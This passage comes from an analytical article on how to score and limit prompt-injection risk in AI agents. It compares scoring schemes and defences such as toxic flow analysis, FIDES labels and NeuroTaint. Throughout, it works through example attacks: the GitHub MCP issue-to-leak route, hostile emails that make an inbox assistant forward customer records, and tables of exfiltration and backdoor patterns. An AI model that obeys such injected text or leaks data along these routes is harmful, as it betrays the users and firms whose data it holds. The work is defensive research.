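Quadri's KYA scores data sensitivity by taking the maximum, so only the most sensitive class of data counts. In Quadri's view, an agent that handles health records is already high-stakes, and access to some internal memos should not raise its score further. For security capabilities KYA uses a sum, because an agent that can both run code and open a command shell is "materially worse" than one that can do either. Each of the two terms is capped at 60 points.

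The argument for the sum is convincing where each power gives an attacker something new. The maximum understates the risk when separate sets of data reveal more together than they do alone. A list of customers' addresses and a calendar of their holidays may each be ordinary personal data, but a burglar with both could work out which homes are empty and when.

The score also sums points for the agent's input sources, where taint enters, up to a cap of 25. An unknown source adds more points than a declared outside service, since Quadri regards a missing declaration as suspicious. The many smaller terms include 5 points that every agent starts with, 4 for each tool that can write, and 8 for each tool that requires administrator rights. Running with no human oversight adds 30, twice the 15 points that Quadri's example gives for handling personal data.

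Adding these terms would miss dangers that come from a combination, so KYA then applies multipliers:

score = min(100, total × min(2, m₁ × m₂ × …))

Each multiplier m belongs to a named combination of conditions and applies only if the agent meets all of them. The combination of running code and accepting user input has a multiplier of 1.5, because one successful injection could give an attacker control of the machine. A marketplace agent that hands work to three or more other agents gets 1.2. No multiplier may be less than 1, and together they can at most double the total. As in a product, the conditions reinforce each other, but a single zero does not make the whole score zero.

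Quadri scored six invented agents with and without the multipliers. The multipliers moved two of them into a higher band. An agent that runs code on user input rose from 63 (high) to 94 (critical), and the marketplace agent rose from 57 (medium) to 68 (high). Agents already near 100 could not rise much. The multipliers therefore matter most for agents with mid-range scores, where a firm is most likely to be unsure how much review to require.

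The examples also show how easily a long formula goes wrong. Quadri gives a loan-review agent a score of 77, which is rated high, and lists 6 points for a tool that can write, 12 for an administrator's tool, 20 for financial data and 30 for running autonomously. These add up to 68, and the stated multiplier of 1.25 raises the total to 85, which is rated critical. Adding the base of 5 points widens the gap. Such discrepancies are a good reason to record each factor's contribution, as KYA does, so that an auditor can check the result.

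### Amplifying the severity of a flaw

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used software security guidance, scores risk by starting with the severity of a particular flaw and adding to it according to the agent's powers. It released version 0.8 of its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) on March 19, 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (AppSec Adventures, 2025) had given 2026 as the expected year for version 1.0.

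OWASP explains the idea with an SQL injection flaw that has a CVSS score of 8.0. In a passive reporting tool, the flaw is dangerous. In an agent that can read the database, interpret what it finds and email the data to a competitor, the same flaw is catastrophic. The formula is:

AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × factor sum / 10 × threat multiplier) × mitigation factor

The factor sum adds the scores of ten features of the agent, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The table gives plausible values for the inbox assistant.

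| Factor | What earns a full point | Assistant | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in live systems without human sign-off | 1 | Sends mail unattended |
| Tools | Broad, high-authority tools, such as control of cloud systems | 0.5 | Has only mail and record tools |
| Language | Plain language directly drives plans and tool use | 1 | Takes its next step from prompts and emails |
| Context | Broad signals from its surroundings drive decisions | 0.5 | Uses only mail and records |
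| Non-determinism | Results vary widely, with weak guards | 1 | Has no check on what it decides to send |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 | Logs tool calls but not reasons |
| Persistence | Keeps memory across sessions | 0.5 | Remembers only within a session |
| Identity | Can take on other roles as it runs | 0 | Has one fixed account |
| Multi-agent | Coordinates with other agents in complex ways | 0 | Works alone |
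| Self-modification | Can alter its tools or write and run code | 0 | Has a fixed configuration |
| **Factor sum** | | **5** | |

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the assistant's weakness to hostile email has a CVSS score of 6.0. The calculation then goes as follows.

1. The gap between the flaw's severity and the top of the scale is 10 − 6.0 = 4.0.
2. A factor sum of 5 out of 10 fills half of this gap, which is 2.0.
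3. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working example exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. At 0.97, the increase is 1.94.
4. Adding the increase to the original severity gives 7.94.
5. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. With weak defences the final score is 7.9, after rounding.

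AIVSS uses the same bands as CVSS, with the same boundaries as SARS, so the assistant's flaw rises from Medium to High. Partial defences would lower its score to 6.6 and strong ones to 5.3, both Medium.

OWASP sets the default threat multiplier at 0.97 because published examples are easy to turn into real attacks. Many attacks on agents are ordinary sentences that anyone can copy, and attackers can also use agents to turn a description of a flaw into a working exploit. The assessor has to assume that defences are weak unless someone can show that they work. Even proven defences can lower the score by no more than a third, a multiplier of 0.67, because OWASP judges that no defence fully removes the risk from unpredictable agents. OWASP calls the 0.67 provisional and wants to adjust it as organisations report results.

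The formula adds a fraction of the gap between a flaw's severity and the maximum score of 10, although OWASP describes an agent's powers as a "force multiplier". A factor sum of 5 and a threat multiplier of 0.97 add 3.9 points to a flaw with a severity of 2.0, but only 0.5 points to one with a severity of 9.0. If an agent had all ten factors in full and attackers were already exploiting its flaws, every flaw would score 10 before mitigation, and the CVSS scores would make no difference. OWASP accepts part of this consequence. In its example, a flaw rises from 2.1 to 7.1, and OWASP advises the firm to restrict the agent's autonomy, tools or memory instead of concentrating on the flaw.

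OWASP calls the CVSS score a "baseline risk floor", but the mitigation factor multiplies the whole total, so it can take the result below that floor. With a factor of 0.67, the assistant scores 5.3 despite a CVSS score of 6.0. The highest possible score with strong defences is 6.7, so a firm that believes its defences are strong will never get a High result. Published defences against injection have done badly under determined attack, so the choice of mitigation factor deserves more scrutiny than any one of the ten features.

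Taint has no factor of its own either. An assessor can reflect it partly in the CVSS score, which covers how an attacker reaches a flaw and what privileges the attack needs. The CVSS score also covers sensitivity, as harm to confidentiality. The ten features mostly describe capability and autonomy, and they all have equal weight, although OWASP lists different features as important for different risks. For tool misuse, it lists autonomy, tools and language, but long-term memory adds as many points as each of these.

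### When harmless tools outweigh a dangerous one

Counting tools is an obvious way to measure capability, and it can go badly wrong. Narayanan and Nagaraj begin with a simple score for agents in a bank:

risk = impact × autonomy + sum of tool weights

Impact runs from 1 to 10 and autonomy from 1 to 5. A tool's weight is 0.5 if it only reads internal data, 1 if it reads from an outside service, 2.5 if it makes reversible changes, and 5 if it makes irreversible changes, such as a wire transfer.

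One simulated agent is an indexer that searches the bank's logs and documents. It has an impact of 2, an autonomy of 1 and 60 tools that only read internal data, so its score is 2 × 1 + 60 × 0.5 = 32. An agent with an impact of 6, an autonomy of 4 and one wire-transfer tool scores 6 × 4 + 5 = 29. The indexer ranks as the greater risk, although it cannot change anything and the other agent can send money out of the bank.

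Narayanan and Nagaraj replace the simple score with a bounded one:

risk = 0.6 × impact × autonomy + 0.4 × min(sum of tool weights, 20)

The highest possible score is now 38, with Tier 1 starting at 28.5 and Tier 2 at 15.2. The indexer scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 20 = 9.2, which puts it in Tier 3. The wire-transfer agent scores 0.6 × 24 + 0.4 × 5 = 16.4, which puts it in Tier 2. Tools add at most 8 points, so they cannot put an agent in Tier 2 on their own.

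In their abstract, they make the stronger claim that the breadth of an agent's tools alone can never raise its tier. That is wrong for an agent near a tier boundary. An agent with an impact of 6, an autonomy of 4 and one internal read-only tool scores 14.6, which is Tier 3. Four more tools of the same kind raise its score to 15.4, which is Tier 2. The capped term also still has the original problem, because the indexer's 60 tools count for 20 and a single wire-transfer tool counts for 5, though the cap limits how much this distorts the ranking.

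KYA has a milder version of the problem. It adds 4 points for every tool that can write and sets no separate cap on the number, so ten tools for saving drafts would add 40 points. SARS and AIVSS rate how powerful the tools are instead of counting them. Some evidence supports giving power more weight than number. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems*, ran suspicious skills in a sandbox and found that confirmed attacks clustered in a few high-permission tools, such as those that run commands, write files or install further skills. Read-only tools accounted for almost none, even though the agents used them often.

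Still, a tool that cannot do damage itself may bring in text that causes damage. Sixty tools that read the bank's own logs add little taint, but sixty that read outside websites would give attackers many more places to leave instructions. A taint score should therefore count the website readers, even though a score for capability alone should probably ignore most of them.

### Weighing risk against current trust

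Shi and colleagues object to giving an agent a fixed set of permissions at all. The same permission to read email lets an agent summarise meeting notes or extract password-reset links, depending on what it has just read. They would permit an action only if trust in the agent at that moment exceeds the action's risk by a sufficient margin:

trust / risk ≥ threshold

Trust is the product of five terms. Three concern the agent's beliefs: where its information came from (provenance), how certain the model is, and whether it reaches the same conclusion when it reasons again. The other two concern its plan: whether the tool comes from a reliable source, and whether the tool's output could bring in hostile text. For provenance, the user's own request scores highest and unverified third-party material scores lowest. Because the terms are multiplied, one very low value makes the whole score low, so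 high certainty and consistency do not make up for a poisoned source.

Risk is the maximum of three terms: the confidentiality of the data, the difficulty of undoing the action, and how far its effects could spread. Publishing something that can't be retracted is therefore risky even if it contains no secrets. If the ratio is high enough, the agent proceeds by itself. In a middle range, the agent must ask the user, and below that the system blocks the action.

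Suppose the inbox assistant is about to send a customer's details, which has an invented risk of 0.8, and the threshold is 1.2. If the user typed the request and every trust term is 1, the ratio is 1.25 and the assistant may proceed. If the request came from a stranger's email with a provenance trust of 0.3, the ratio is about 0.38 and the system steps in. The assistant could still answer that stranger's question about the returns policy, since an action with a risk of 0.2 gives a ratio of 1.5. A fixed score for the whole agent could not distinguish these cases. But a customer who emails to ask about her own order is also a stranger, so her request would also have a ratio of about 0.38 and the system would step in.

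One of the paper's two case studies simulates an injection hidden in an image, but the other has no attacker. In December 2025, an agent on the Doubao AI Phone tried to grab tickets for users by tapping the screen faster than a person could, and services such as WeChat and Alipay froze their accounts. Shi and colleagues assign a belief trust of 1.0, a tool trust of 0.9, a value of 0.2 for the robotic tapping and a risk of 0.9. The ratio is 1.0 × 0.9 × 0.2 / 0.9 = 0.2, far below their threshold of 1.2, so their system would have blocked the taps.

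A well-behaved agent would also have missed the threshold of 1.2. If it had tapped at human speed and scored a full 1.0 instead of 0.2, the ratio would have been only 1.0. If no trust term can exceed 1, an action with a risk above about 0.83 can never pass, even when the user personally asks for it. Perhaps payments should always need confirmation, but a firm should decide that openly rather than let it follow unnoticed from the formula. Shi and colleagues also define the term scored at 0.2 as the safety of what a tool returns, but in the example they use it to grade how human the tapping looked.

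They defend the move to run-time scoring with a proof that no program can decide in advance whether any given agent will ever take a forbidden action. The proof concerns a perfect checker for arbitrary agents, so it does not rule out simpler guarantees about a particular agent. If the inbox assistant's account has no permission to delete records, the firm can be sure that the assistant will not use that account to delete them, without predicting what the model will do. Run-time scoring is more useful for the actions that remain possible, where the decision to allow an action depends on which text led the agent to request it.

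## The view that risk lies in the path from input to action

Yes-or-no tests and graded scores are both based on what an agent has. A third approach is based on where data can travel. On this view, the combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send messages can do harm only if the untrusted text can influence a route from the private data to the outside world.

Suppose the inbox assistant begins each day in a fresh session by emailing customers the status of their orders. The firm's software then turns off the assistant's ability to send mail, and the assistant reads the new messages and sorts them into folders. A check like Bernstein's, which combines the tags of every tool in the session, would refuse this agent because it has all three parts of the lethal trifecta. But a stranger's email can't make the assistant send anything, because it can no longer send mail by the time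 it opens the first message. Meta's Rule of Two partly allows for this by letting an agent give up one property before it gains another.

### Toxic flow analysis

Invariant Labs (2025), the research division of the security company Snyk, proposed a way to search for dangerous routes before an attacker uses them. It calls such a route a toxic flow. The method has four stages:

1. List the tools that the agent can call, including those from separately installed servers.
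2. Label each tool by how far its output can be trusted, how sensitive its data is, and whether it could serve as a sink for stolen data.
3. Build a graph of the sequences in which the agent might use the tools.
4. Search the graph for sequences that would break security, and score them.

According to Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025), toxic flow analysis combines an agent's configuration with records of what the agent does in production. Snyk released an early version in MCP-scan, a tool that examines the MCP servers installed on a user's machine.

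Two of the inventors, Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marco Milanta, had earlier demonstrated the attack on GitHub's MCP server, which follows a simple toxic flow:

public issue (untrusted) → private projects (sensitive) → public change (sink)

Each tool worked as its makers intended, so someone inspecting the tools one at a time would have found nothing wrong.

The inbox assistant has a similar route. If it uses each of its three tools once, there are six possible orders. An attacker can get customer records out in only two of them, where the assistant fetches mail and opens a record before it sends anything. In the other four, it sends either before fetching mail, so no stranger has influenced the message, or before opening a record, so it has no record to send.

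But the model chooses the order of the tool calls. Invariant Labs argues that an assessor must therefore consider every possible combination of tools, and an agent with 20 tools has more than a million. If any tool can follow any other, a toxic flow exists whenever the tools' tags cover untrusted input, private data and external communication, so the graph gives the same result as combining the tags. It gives a better result only where something restricts the order of the calls or the data that a tool can receive, such as code that turns off sending once the assistant has fetched mail. Even without such restrictions, the graph is useful for finding the step to block. Neither announcement gives a formula for the score or an error rate, so how well the ranking works is hard to judge.

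### Combining harmless skills

Tools that each pass inspection can still combine to create a path from input to harmful action. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, measured how often this might happen among 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry. They searched each skill's instructions and code for eight capabilities, such as reading files or making outbound network connections, and defined ten forbidden combinations. For example, software that can read files and connect to the internet could steal data.

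Of the 1,520 skills, 869 had a forbidden combination on their own. The other 651 passed and can form 211,575 pairs. In 47,075 of those pairs (22.25%), the two skills together had a forbidden combination.

Wang and colleagues then removed the forbidden patterns one at a time to see how far the flagged share would fall. They also had a person review 20 flagged cases for each pattern.

| Pattern | Capabilities | Fall in flagged share if removed (percentage points) | Cases upheld, out of 20 |
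|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | Read files, connect out | 9.79 | 2 |
| Environment exfiltration | Read system settings, connect out | 0.70 | 5 |
| System reconnaissance | Read system information, connect out | 0.30 | 3 |
| Persistent backdoor | Write files, start programs | 0.27 | 5 |
| Credential theft | Use credentials, connect out | 0.26 | 5 |
| Privilege escalation | Read system settings, start programs | 0.09 | 9 |
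| Reverse shell | Accept connections, start programs | 0.01 | 1 |
| Lethal trifecta | Use credentials, read files, connect out | 0 | 5 |
| Lateral movement | Use credentials, connect out, start programs | 0 | 2 |
| Dropper | Connect out, write files, start programs | 0 | 2 |

Data exfiltration accounts for much of the total, and no other pattern changes the total by as much as one percentage point. Credential theft matches 13,568 pairs, but nearly all of them also match another pattern, so the scanner would flag them anyway. The last three patterns make no difference because each contains a shorter pattern from the table.

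Based on a review of flagged cases, weighted by how common each pattern is, Wang and colleagues estimate that 18.2% of flagged cases are real risks, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.3% to 27.4%. The reviewer confirmed data exfiltration, the pattern behind most of the flags, in only two of 20 cases. The review was not fully independent, because two language models had marked each case beforehand and the reviewer could see their answers. When the models agreed, the reviewer never overruled them.

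The capability labels are also weak. Wang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 relabel 50 of the skills and compared its labels with the scanner's using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The average kappa was 0.17. Agreement was moderate for outbound connections, at 0.50, but only 0.03 for reading files and −0.06 for reading system information. The largest pattern therefore depends on file-reading labels, for which agreement was barely above chance.

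None of the ten patterns requires untrusted content. Even the one named after Willison's trifecta replaces it with a further condition on private data. The 22% is therefore an upper estimate of how many pairs could carry out a forbidden action, and does not measure whether an attacker could make them do so. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues directly asked six models to download and run a script, changing only the skills described in the prompt. The models were no more likely to agree with a pair that the scanner had flagged for this kind of attack (11 of 18 trials) than with an unrelated pair (12 of 18) or no skills (17 of 18).

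### Finding routes in an agent's code

A flow graph depends on accurate labels, but a tool's description may leave out part of what its code does. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) builds the graph from the agent's source code instead. In its example, a news tool stores its access token in memory that the agent's other tools share. Another tool is supposed to sync the user's preferences, but it sends everything in that memory to a preferences server. If the agent calls the news tool and then the preferences tool, the token goes to a server that doesn't need it, even if no attacker is involved.

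ACaM uses ordinary program analysis to trace data through files, shared memory and network connections. It uses a language model only for questions of meaning, such as whether a line of code checks someone's privileges. The model's answers cannot override what the program analysis has established.

ACaM labels the sensitivity of data as public, internal or secret. When the program combines two pieces of data, the result takes the higher label. This works for leaks, because anything that contains a secret should count as secret, but not for injection, because untrusted data is often public. For example, if the agent combines a web page, which is labeled public, with a secret token, the result is labeled secret, and the label does not record that a stranger wrote part of the text.

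Santra and colleagues therefore keep separate tracks for exfiltration and injection. The exfiltration track checks whether sensitive data reaches an outside destination. The injection track checks whether untrusted data reaches the agent's memory, its shared state or the model. In the example, the access token is on the exfiltration track, and the news articles from the web are on the injection track.

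ACaM analyzed 43 agents from public code repositories and found 123 paths that could run code or expose credentials. Santra and colleagues confirmed by hand that all of these paths exist in the code, and they built working exploits for ten of ACaM's more serious findings. Attackers cannot always use a path that exists in the code, so the number of exploitable paths remains uncertain. ACaM also needs Python source code, so it cannot analyze remote services whose code the firm cannot see.

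### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control can apply similar labels to each piece of data while the agent is running. It updates the labels as data combines and blocks any flow that they forbid. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft that uses this approach.

FIDES gives each piece of data a pair of labels, so it can record that data is both untrusted and secret. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality label is, in the simplest version, either public or secret. Combined data is untrusted if any part of it is untrusted, and secret if any part is secret:

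(untrusted, public) + (trusted, secret) = (untrusted, secret)

A more detailed confidentiality label lists who may read the data. When data is combined, only people who may read every part may read the result. If Ann and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both. Anything the model writes gets the combined label of everything in its context, because FIDES cannot precisely track which parts influenced the output.

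The table follows these labels through an example in which a stranger asks the inbox assistant to forward details of the firm's ten largest customers to an "audit" address.

| Step | Label of the new data | Label of the whole context |
|---|---|---|
| Start: the user types the request | Trusted; anyone may read | Trusted; anyone may read |
| 1. The assistant fetches the stranger's email | Untrusted; the stranger and staff may read | Untrusted; the stranger and staff may read |
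| 2. It opens the customer records | Trusted; only staff may read | Untrusted; only staff may read |
| 3. It asks to email the details to the "audit" address | Untrusted; only staff may read | Untrusted; only staff may read |

Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels against the firm's policy. Costa and colleagues give two basic rules:

- **Consequential actions:** the agent may take an action with serious effects only if the request and its inputs are trusted.
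- **Confidentiality:** the agent may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

The email to the "audit" address breaks both rules. Opening the records at step 2 was allowed because the firm in this example does not treat looking something up as consequential.

By contrast, a reply to an honest customer's question satisfies the confidentiality rule if she and the staff may read her record, because they may then also read the combined context. The reply still breaks the rule on consequential actions, because her email is as untrusted as any other stranger's. The firm could decide to apply only the confidentiality rule to replies. An attacker might then make the assistant write nonsense to a customer, but could not make it send the attacker someone else's record. Costa and colleagues say that the confidentiality rule alone limits the effects of injection but does not prevent it.

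If the firm kept both rules, one email from a stranger would stop the assistant from replying to anyone for the rest of the session. FIDES reduces this problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the context, FIDES stores the data and gives the planning model only a placeholder. The planning model can pass the placeholder to another tool without reading the data, for example to send three emails to the user's Slack account.

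If the planner needs information from the hidden text, it can query a separate model that has no tools, an arrangement Willison proposed. It can also limit the answer to yes or no, which leaves an attacker little room to insert instructions. To schedule a meeting, the planner could have the separate model check whether an email requests one. If the answer is yes, the separate model could then extract the date and names without showing them to the planner. An attacker could still get a false meeting into the calendar, but could not easily redirect the planner to a different task.

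### What FIDES prevents and what it costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attack tasks in four simulated settings. The agents used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the tested version of FIDES did not restrict the separate model's answers. Against a basic agent with no defences, 152 injections succeeded. When the model was told to discard unnecessary tools before starting, 20 succeeded. Against FIDES, 21 succeeded with its policy checks off and none with them on. These counts exclude cases that Costa and colleagues reviewed by hand and judged harmless or wrongly scored, including three against FIDES with its checks on.

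No attack succeeded against the basic agent either once Costa and colleagues added the policy checks, so the checks alone were enough to stop this set of attacks. But the checks had an advantage, because Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels covered every place where one of these attacks could begin. A firm would have to work out for itself which fields outsiders can influence, and FIDES could miss an attack through a field that the firm wrongly trusted.

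The checks also prevented a lot of legitimate work. The table shows the percentage of user tasks that each agent completed when not under attack. The averages give each setting equal weight.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

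Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than the basic agent, but both agents in that comparison have checks. FIDES's completion rate is about 34 percentage points lower than an unprotected agent's, partly because GPT-4o had trouble with placeholders. With o1, a stronger reasoning model from OpenAI, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, and its average lead over the basic agent with checks doubled to 16 points.

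A better model cannot recover all of the loss, because many of the failures happen by design. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so FIDES blocks the payment. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's refund example raises the same difficulty, because an agent's legitimate work can depend on what an outsider writes.

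Trusted labels also don't guarantee a sensible decision. One task was to change the user's password if the agent found a suspicious payment. The agent judged a payment suspicious by its size, without reading the untrusted description, and changed the password. FIDES allowed the change because the context was still labeled trusted.

### Label creep

Under these rules, combining data can only make a label more restrictive. Over a long session, nearly everything may end up labeled untrusted and secret, and the labels then no longer help to separate safe actions from dangerous ones. This buildup of restrictions is called label creep. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, calls it "label explosion".

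The inbox assistant could have this problem after opening just two records. One customer and the staff are allowed to read the first record, while another customer and the staff may read the second. Once both records are in the context, only the staff may read what the model writes, so the assistant can't reply to either customer.

The firm could start a new session for each email, so that the records never mix. Keeping them separate is harder if the agent has long-term memory. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a session that contains a user's preference (trusted and public), a private email (trusted and secret) and an extract from a web page (untrusted and public). If the whole session has one label, that label must be untrusted and secret. Anything the agent remembers from the session then gets the same label, including the harmless preference.

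AgentKernel, a proposed operating system for agents, labels each memory separately. It divides the conversation by source, identifies which parts support a given memory, and looks for the least restrictive label that those parts justify. A remembered preference can then stay trusted and public even if the agent also read a web page that day.

Zou and colleagues acknowledge that both approaches have drawbacks. A session label never misses a source of taint within the session, but it restricts so much harmless data that they consider it impractical for interactive agents. An item label keeps more of the memory usable, but only if the system correctly identifies where each item came from. An attacker could write text that blurs the boundary between sources, so that a memory based partly on hostile text gets a trusted label. As a further safeguard, AgentKernel limits the files and network addresses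 that each tool can use, regardless of the label. The case for item labels is a design argument, and no experiment shows how often attackers could cause items to be mislabelled.

Another way to counter label creep is to permit exceptions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes declassification, which releases specified secret data, and endorsement, which treats selected untrusted data as trusted for a particular purpose. The inbox firm might endorse an order number in a customer's email after checking that the order exists. But every exception opens a route that the labels would have blocked, so the firm has to control who can approve one. Confirming the sender's identity isn't enough, because it doesn't show that the message's contents are safe.

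### Tracing what influenced an action

Conservative labels treat everything in the context as a possible influence on what the agent does next. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, try to identify the actual influences. Their system, NeuroTaint, examines the log of a finished run and looks for links between untrusted sources and sensitive actions. It works as follows:

1. It builds a graph of the sources, tool calls and memories in the log. When the agent stores something in memory, NeuroTaint stores the source label with it, so the link survives into later sessions.
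2. For each sensitive action, it compares what the agent sent or wrote with the possible sources. It looks for a unique marker planted in the source, shared wording and similar meaning. It also compares the action with short sections of long documents, where a small hostile passage might otherwise get lost.
3. If it finds no match, it asks a language model whether the agent would have taken the same action if neutral text had replaced the source.

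The last step covers cases where hostile text changes a decision without appearing in the result. Suppose an email falsely claims that company policy requires the assistant to forward all messages to a certain address, and the assistant later forwards an ordinary customer message there. Nothing in the forwarded message resembles the false policy, but the assistant would not have forwarded it without that policy.

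Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, untrusted content is supposed to influence a sensitive action, and in the other half it is not. They compared NeuroTaint with FIDES, running each scenario five times and taking the majority result.

| System | Influences found, out of 200 | False alarms, out of 200 | Share of alarms that were correct |
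|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 187 | 16 | 92.1% |
| FIDES | 108 | 106 | 50.5% |

Many of FIDES's false alarms came from runs in which the agent read an untrusted source and later took a sensitive action for unrelated reasons. For example, an agent might read a web page and then write a report that uses nothing from it. These results support the view that a possible path from input to action is poor evidence that the input influenced the action.

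These results are much weaker evidence about how well FIDES prevents attacks. Cai and colleagues designed the benchmark around the kinds of influence NeuroTaint is meant to detect, while Costa and colleagues designed FIDES to block unsafe calls. The version of FIDES in the comparison also seems to differ from the original. It raised no alarms on four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. Cai and colleagues say FIDES cannot detect a web page that makes an agent choose a different tool. But in Costa and colleagues' design, any call the planner makes after reading such a page is untrusted, so the rule on consequential actions should catch it.

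The two systems performed almost identically on InjecAgent, an existing benchmark that labels unsafe actions instead of influence. NeuroTaint scored 0.994 and FIDES scored 0.993 on the benchmark's basic version, using a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms where 1 is perfect.

The result also depends on which model runs the agent. With Claude Opus 4.6 instead of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, NeuroTaint found only 54.7% of the intended influences. Cai and colleagues suggest that the stronger model stopped some attacks before they reached a sensitive action, so the log contained no influence to find. The benchmark still counts these cases as misses because its labels are based on what each scenario was meant to do.

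NeuroTaint's audit adds about a quarter of a second per run on average, so a firm could check every log. But the audit runs afterwards, so the firm would learn which email caused a leak only after the assistant had sent the records.

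## Does reducing any one factor lower the risk?

The firm with the inbox assistant could make it safer by letting fewer strangers write to it, showing it less customer data, or taking away some of its tools. Any of these changes might lower the assistant's risk score, its expected harm (the average loss the firm can expect over time), or both. The score can fall sharply even when a change stops no attacks, and a change that prevents most of a loss sometimes leaves the score the same.

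### Monotone scores

A score is monotone if it never rises when one of its factors falls and the others stay the same. For a score f that depends on taint T, sensitivity S and capability C, this means that

f(T′, S, C) ≤ f(T, S, C) whenever T′ < T,

and likewise for S and C. The score is strictly monotone if any cut to any factor always produces a lower score, so that < replaces ≤.

Lowering one factor never raises the result of the sum, the product, the maximum or the AND test. The table shows how each result changes when the firm cuts one of the assistant's grades. The AND test here counts a factor as present at any grade above 0.

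| Change | Grades (T, S, C) | Sum | Product | Maximum | All three present? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 2, 3 | 8 | 18 | 3 | Yes |
| Taint to 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 | Yes |
| Taint to 0 | 0, 2, 3 | 5 | 0 | 3 | No |
| Sensitivity to 1 | 3, 1, 3 | 7 | 9 | 3 | Yes |
| Sensitivity to 0 | 3, 0, 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 | No |
| Capability to 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 | Yes |
| Capability to 0 | 3, 2, 0 | 5 | 0 | 3 | No |

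Only the sum falls every time a factor is reduced. The product falls as long as the other two grades are above 0. The payroll agent has a taint of 0, so its product is 0 both before and after the firm removes its power to make payments. The result of the AND test changes only when a cut takes a factor below the cut-off. If the cut-off were 2, every cut to 1 in the table would be enough to pass. The maximum stays at 3 in every row because taint or capability is still 3, and the firm would have to lower both to reduce it.

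A cap can also keep the score unchanged when a factor is reduced. Because Narayanan and Nagaraj cap the points for tools, the bank could remove 20 of the indexer's 60 read-only tools without changing the indexer's score of 9.2. Quadri's KYA caps the total score at 100, so an agent with 140 points has to lose more than 40 before its score changes.

The Skill Agentic Risk Score has no cap, but no single dimension can change it much. A skill with a 3 on all five dimensions scores 27 / 2.7 = 10. If its developer rewrites it so that no free text can affect what it does, Instruction Fidelity Risk drops from 3 to 0 and the score drops to 21 / 2.7, or about 7.8. On the four-band scale, this moves the skill from Critical to High. In *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection*, Hossain and colleagues use three bands, and the skill stays in the top one, which starts at 7.0 and is labeled "malicious". They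 give a skill that verdict only if a sandbox run also produces evidence of harm. Cutting a different dimension to 0 instead would leave the score at 7.8 or 8.3.

Whether 7.8 is too high depends on which danger it measures. A skill may be dangerous even if no outsider can steer it, because its author can write fixed instructions that steal private keys. But 7.8 makes little sense as a measure of prompt injection risk for a skill that no injected text can influence. Hossain and colleagues give data sensitivity and irreversibility less weight because these amplify an exploit without providing a way in. But amplifying an exploit that can't happen adds no risk, so their reasoning supports multiplying the factors.

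If nothing else changed, reducing a factor would also never raise expected harm. Removing a tool can't create a new attack, because any attack that works without the tool would have worked with it. In practice, however, the attacker tries another route, the model picks another tool for the same job, and the people in charge become less careful. A factor that an assessor has marked as absent may also still be contributing to harm.

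### Harm without private data

In the online discussion *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (posting as simonw, 2025) explained why the flaw he sees in the Rule of Two is hard to fix. An agent that takes untrusted input and can change state can do harm even without access to private data, but an exception for that pair would make the rule less simple.

Suppose the inbox firm has another agent that reads suggestions from the public and edits the firm's help pages. The agent holds no secrets, but a stranger could still persuade it to replace the firm's bank details with his own, and customers would then pay him. An assessor who counts only secrets as sensitive would grade this agent 3, 0, 3. Its product would be 0, and it would pass the AND test.

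Meta's broad reading of property B answers much of the objection, because the help pages count as a sensitive system if customers rely on them. In Meta's example of an email agent without B, the agent runs in a test environment, where a successful injection has no meaningful effect. Meta also claims only that the rule prevents the most severe results of prompt injection.

The broad reading makes the rule safer but harder to apply. If B includes every system that matters, an agent without B can't do serious harm, almost by definition. B also overlaps with C, because the power to edit the help pages is both access to a sensitive system and an ability to change state. A developer who has removed an agent's access to private data therefore can't assume that the agent lacks B.

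### Cutting taint

A firm can reduce taint by excluding sources or by filtering them. With exclusion, the assistant reads mail only from people on a list, while a filter lets anyone write and tries to catch hostile text. An assessor might lower the taint grade from 3 to 1 in either case, but filtering leaves an attacker with an easier task. He only has to find wording that the filter misses, and he can keep trying, whereas exclusion forces him to take over a trusted account or get a trusted person to forward his text.

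*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and 12 colleagues, is the study mentioned earlier that broke most of 12 published defences. Willison (2025), in the newsletter *New prompt injection papers*, describes the three automated methods they used:

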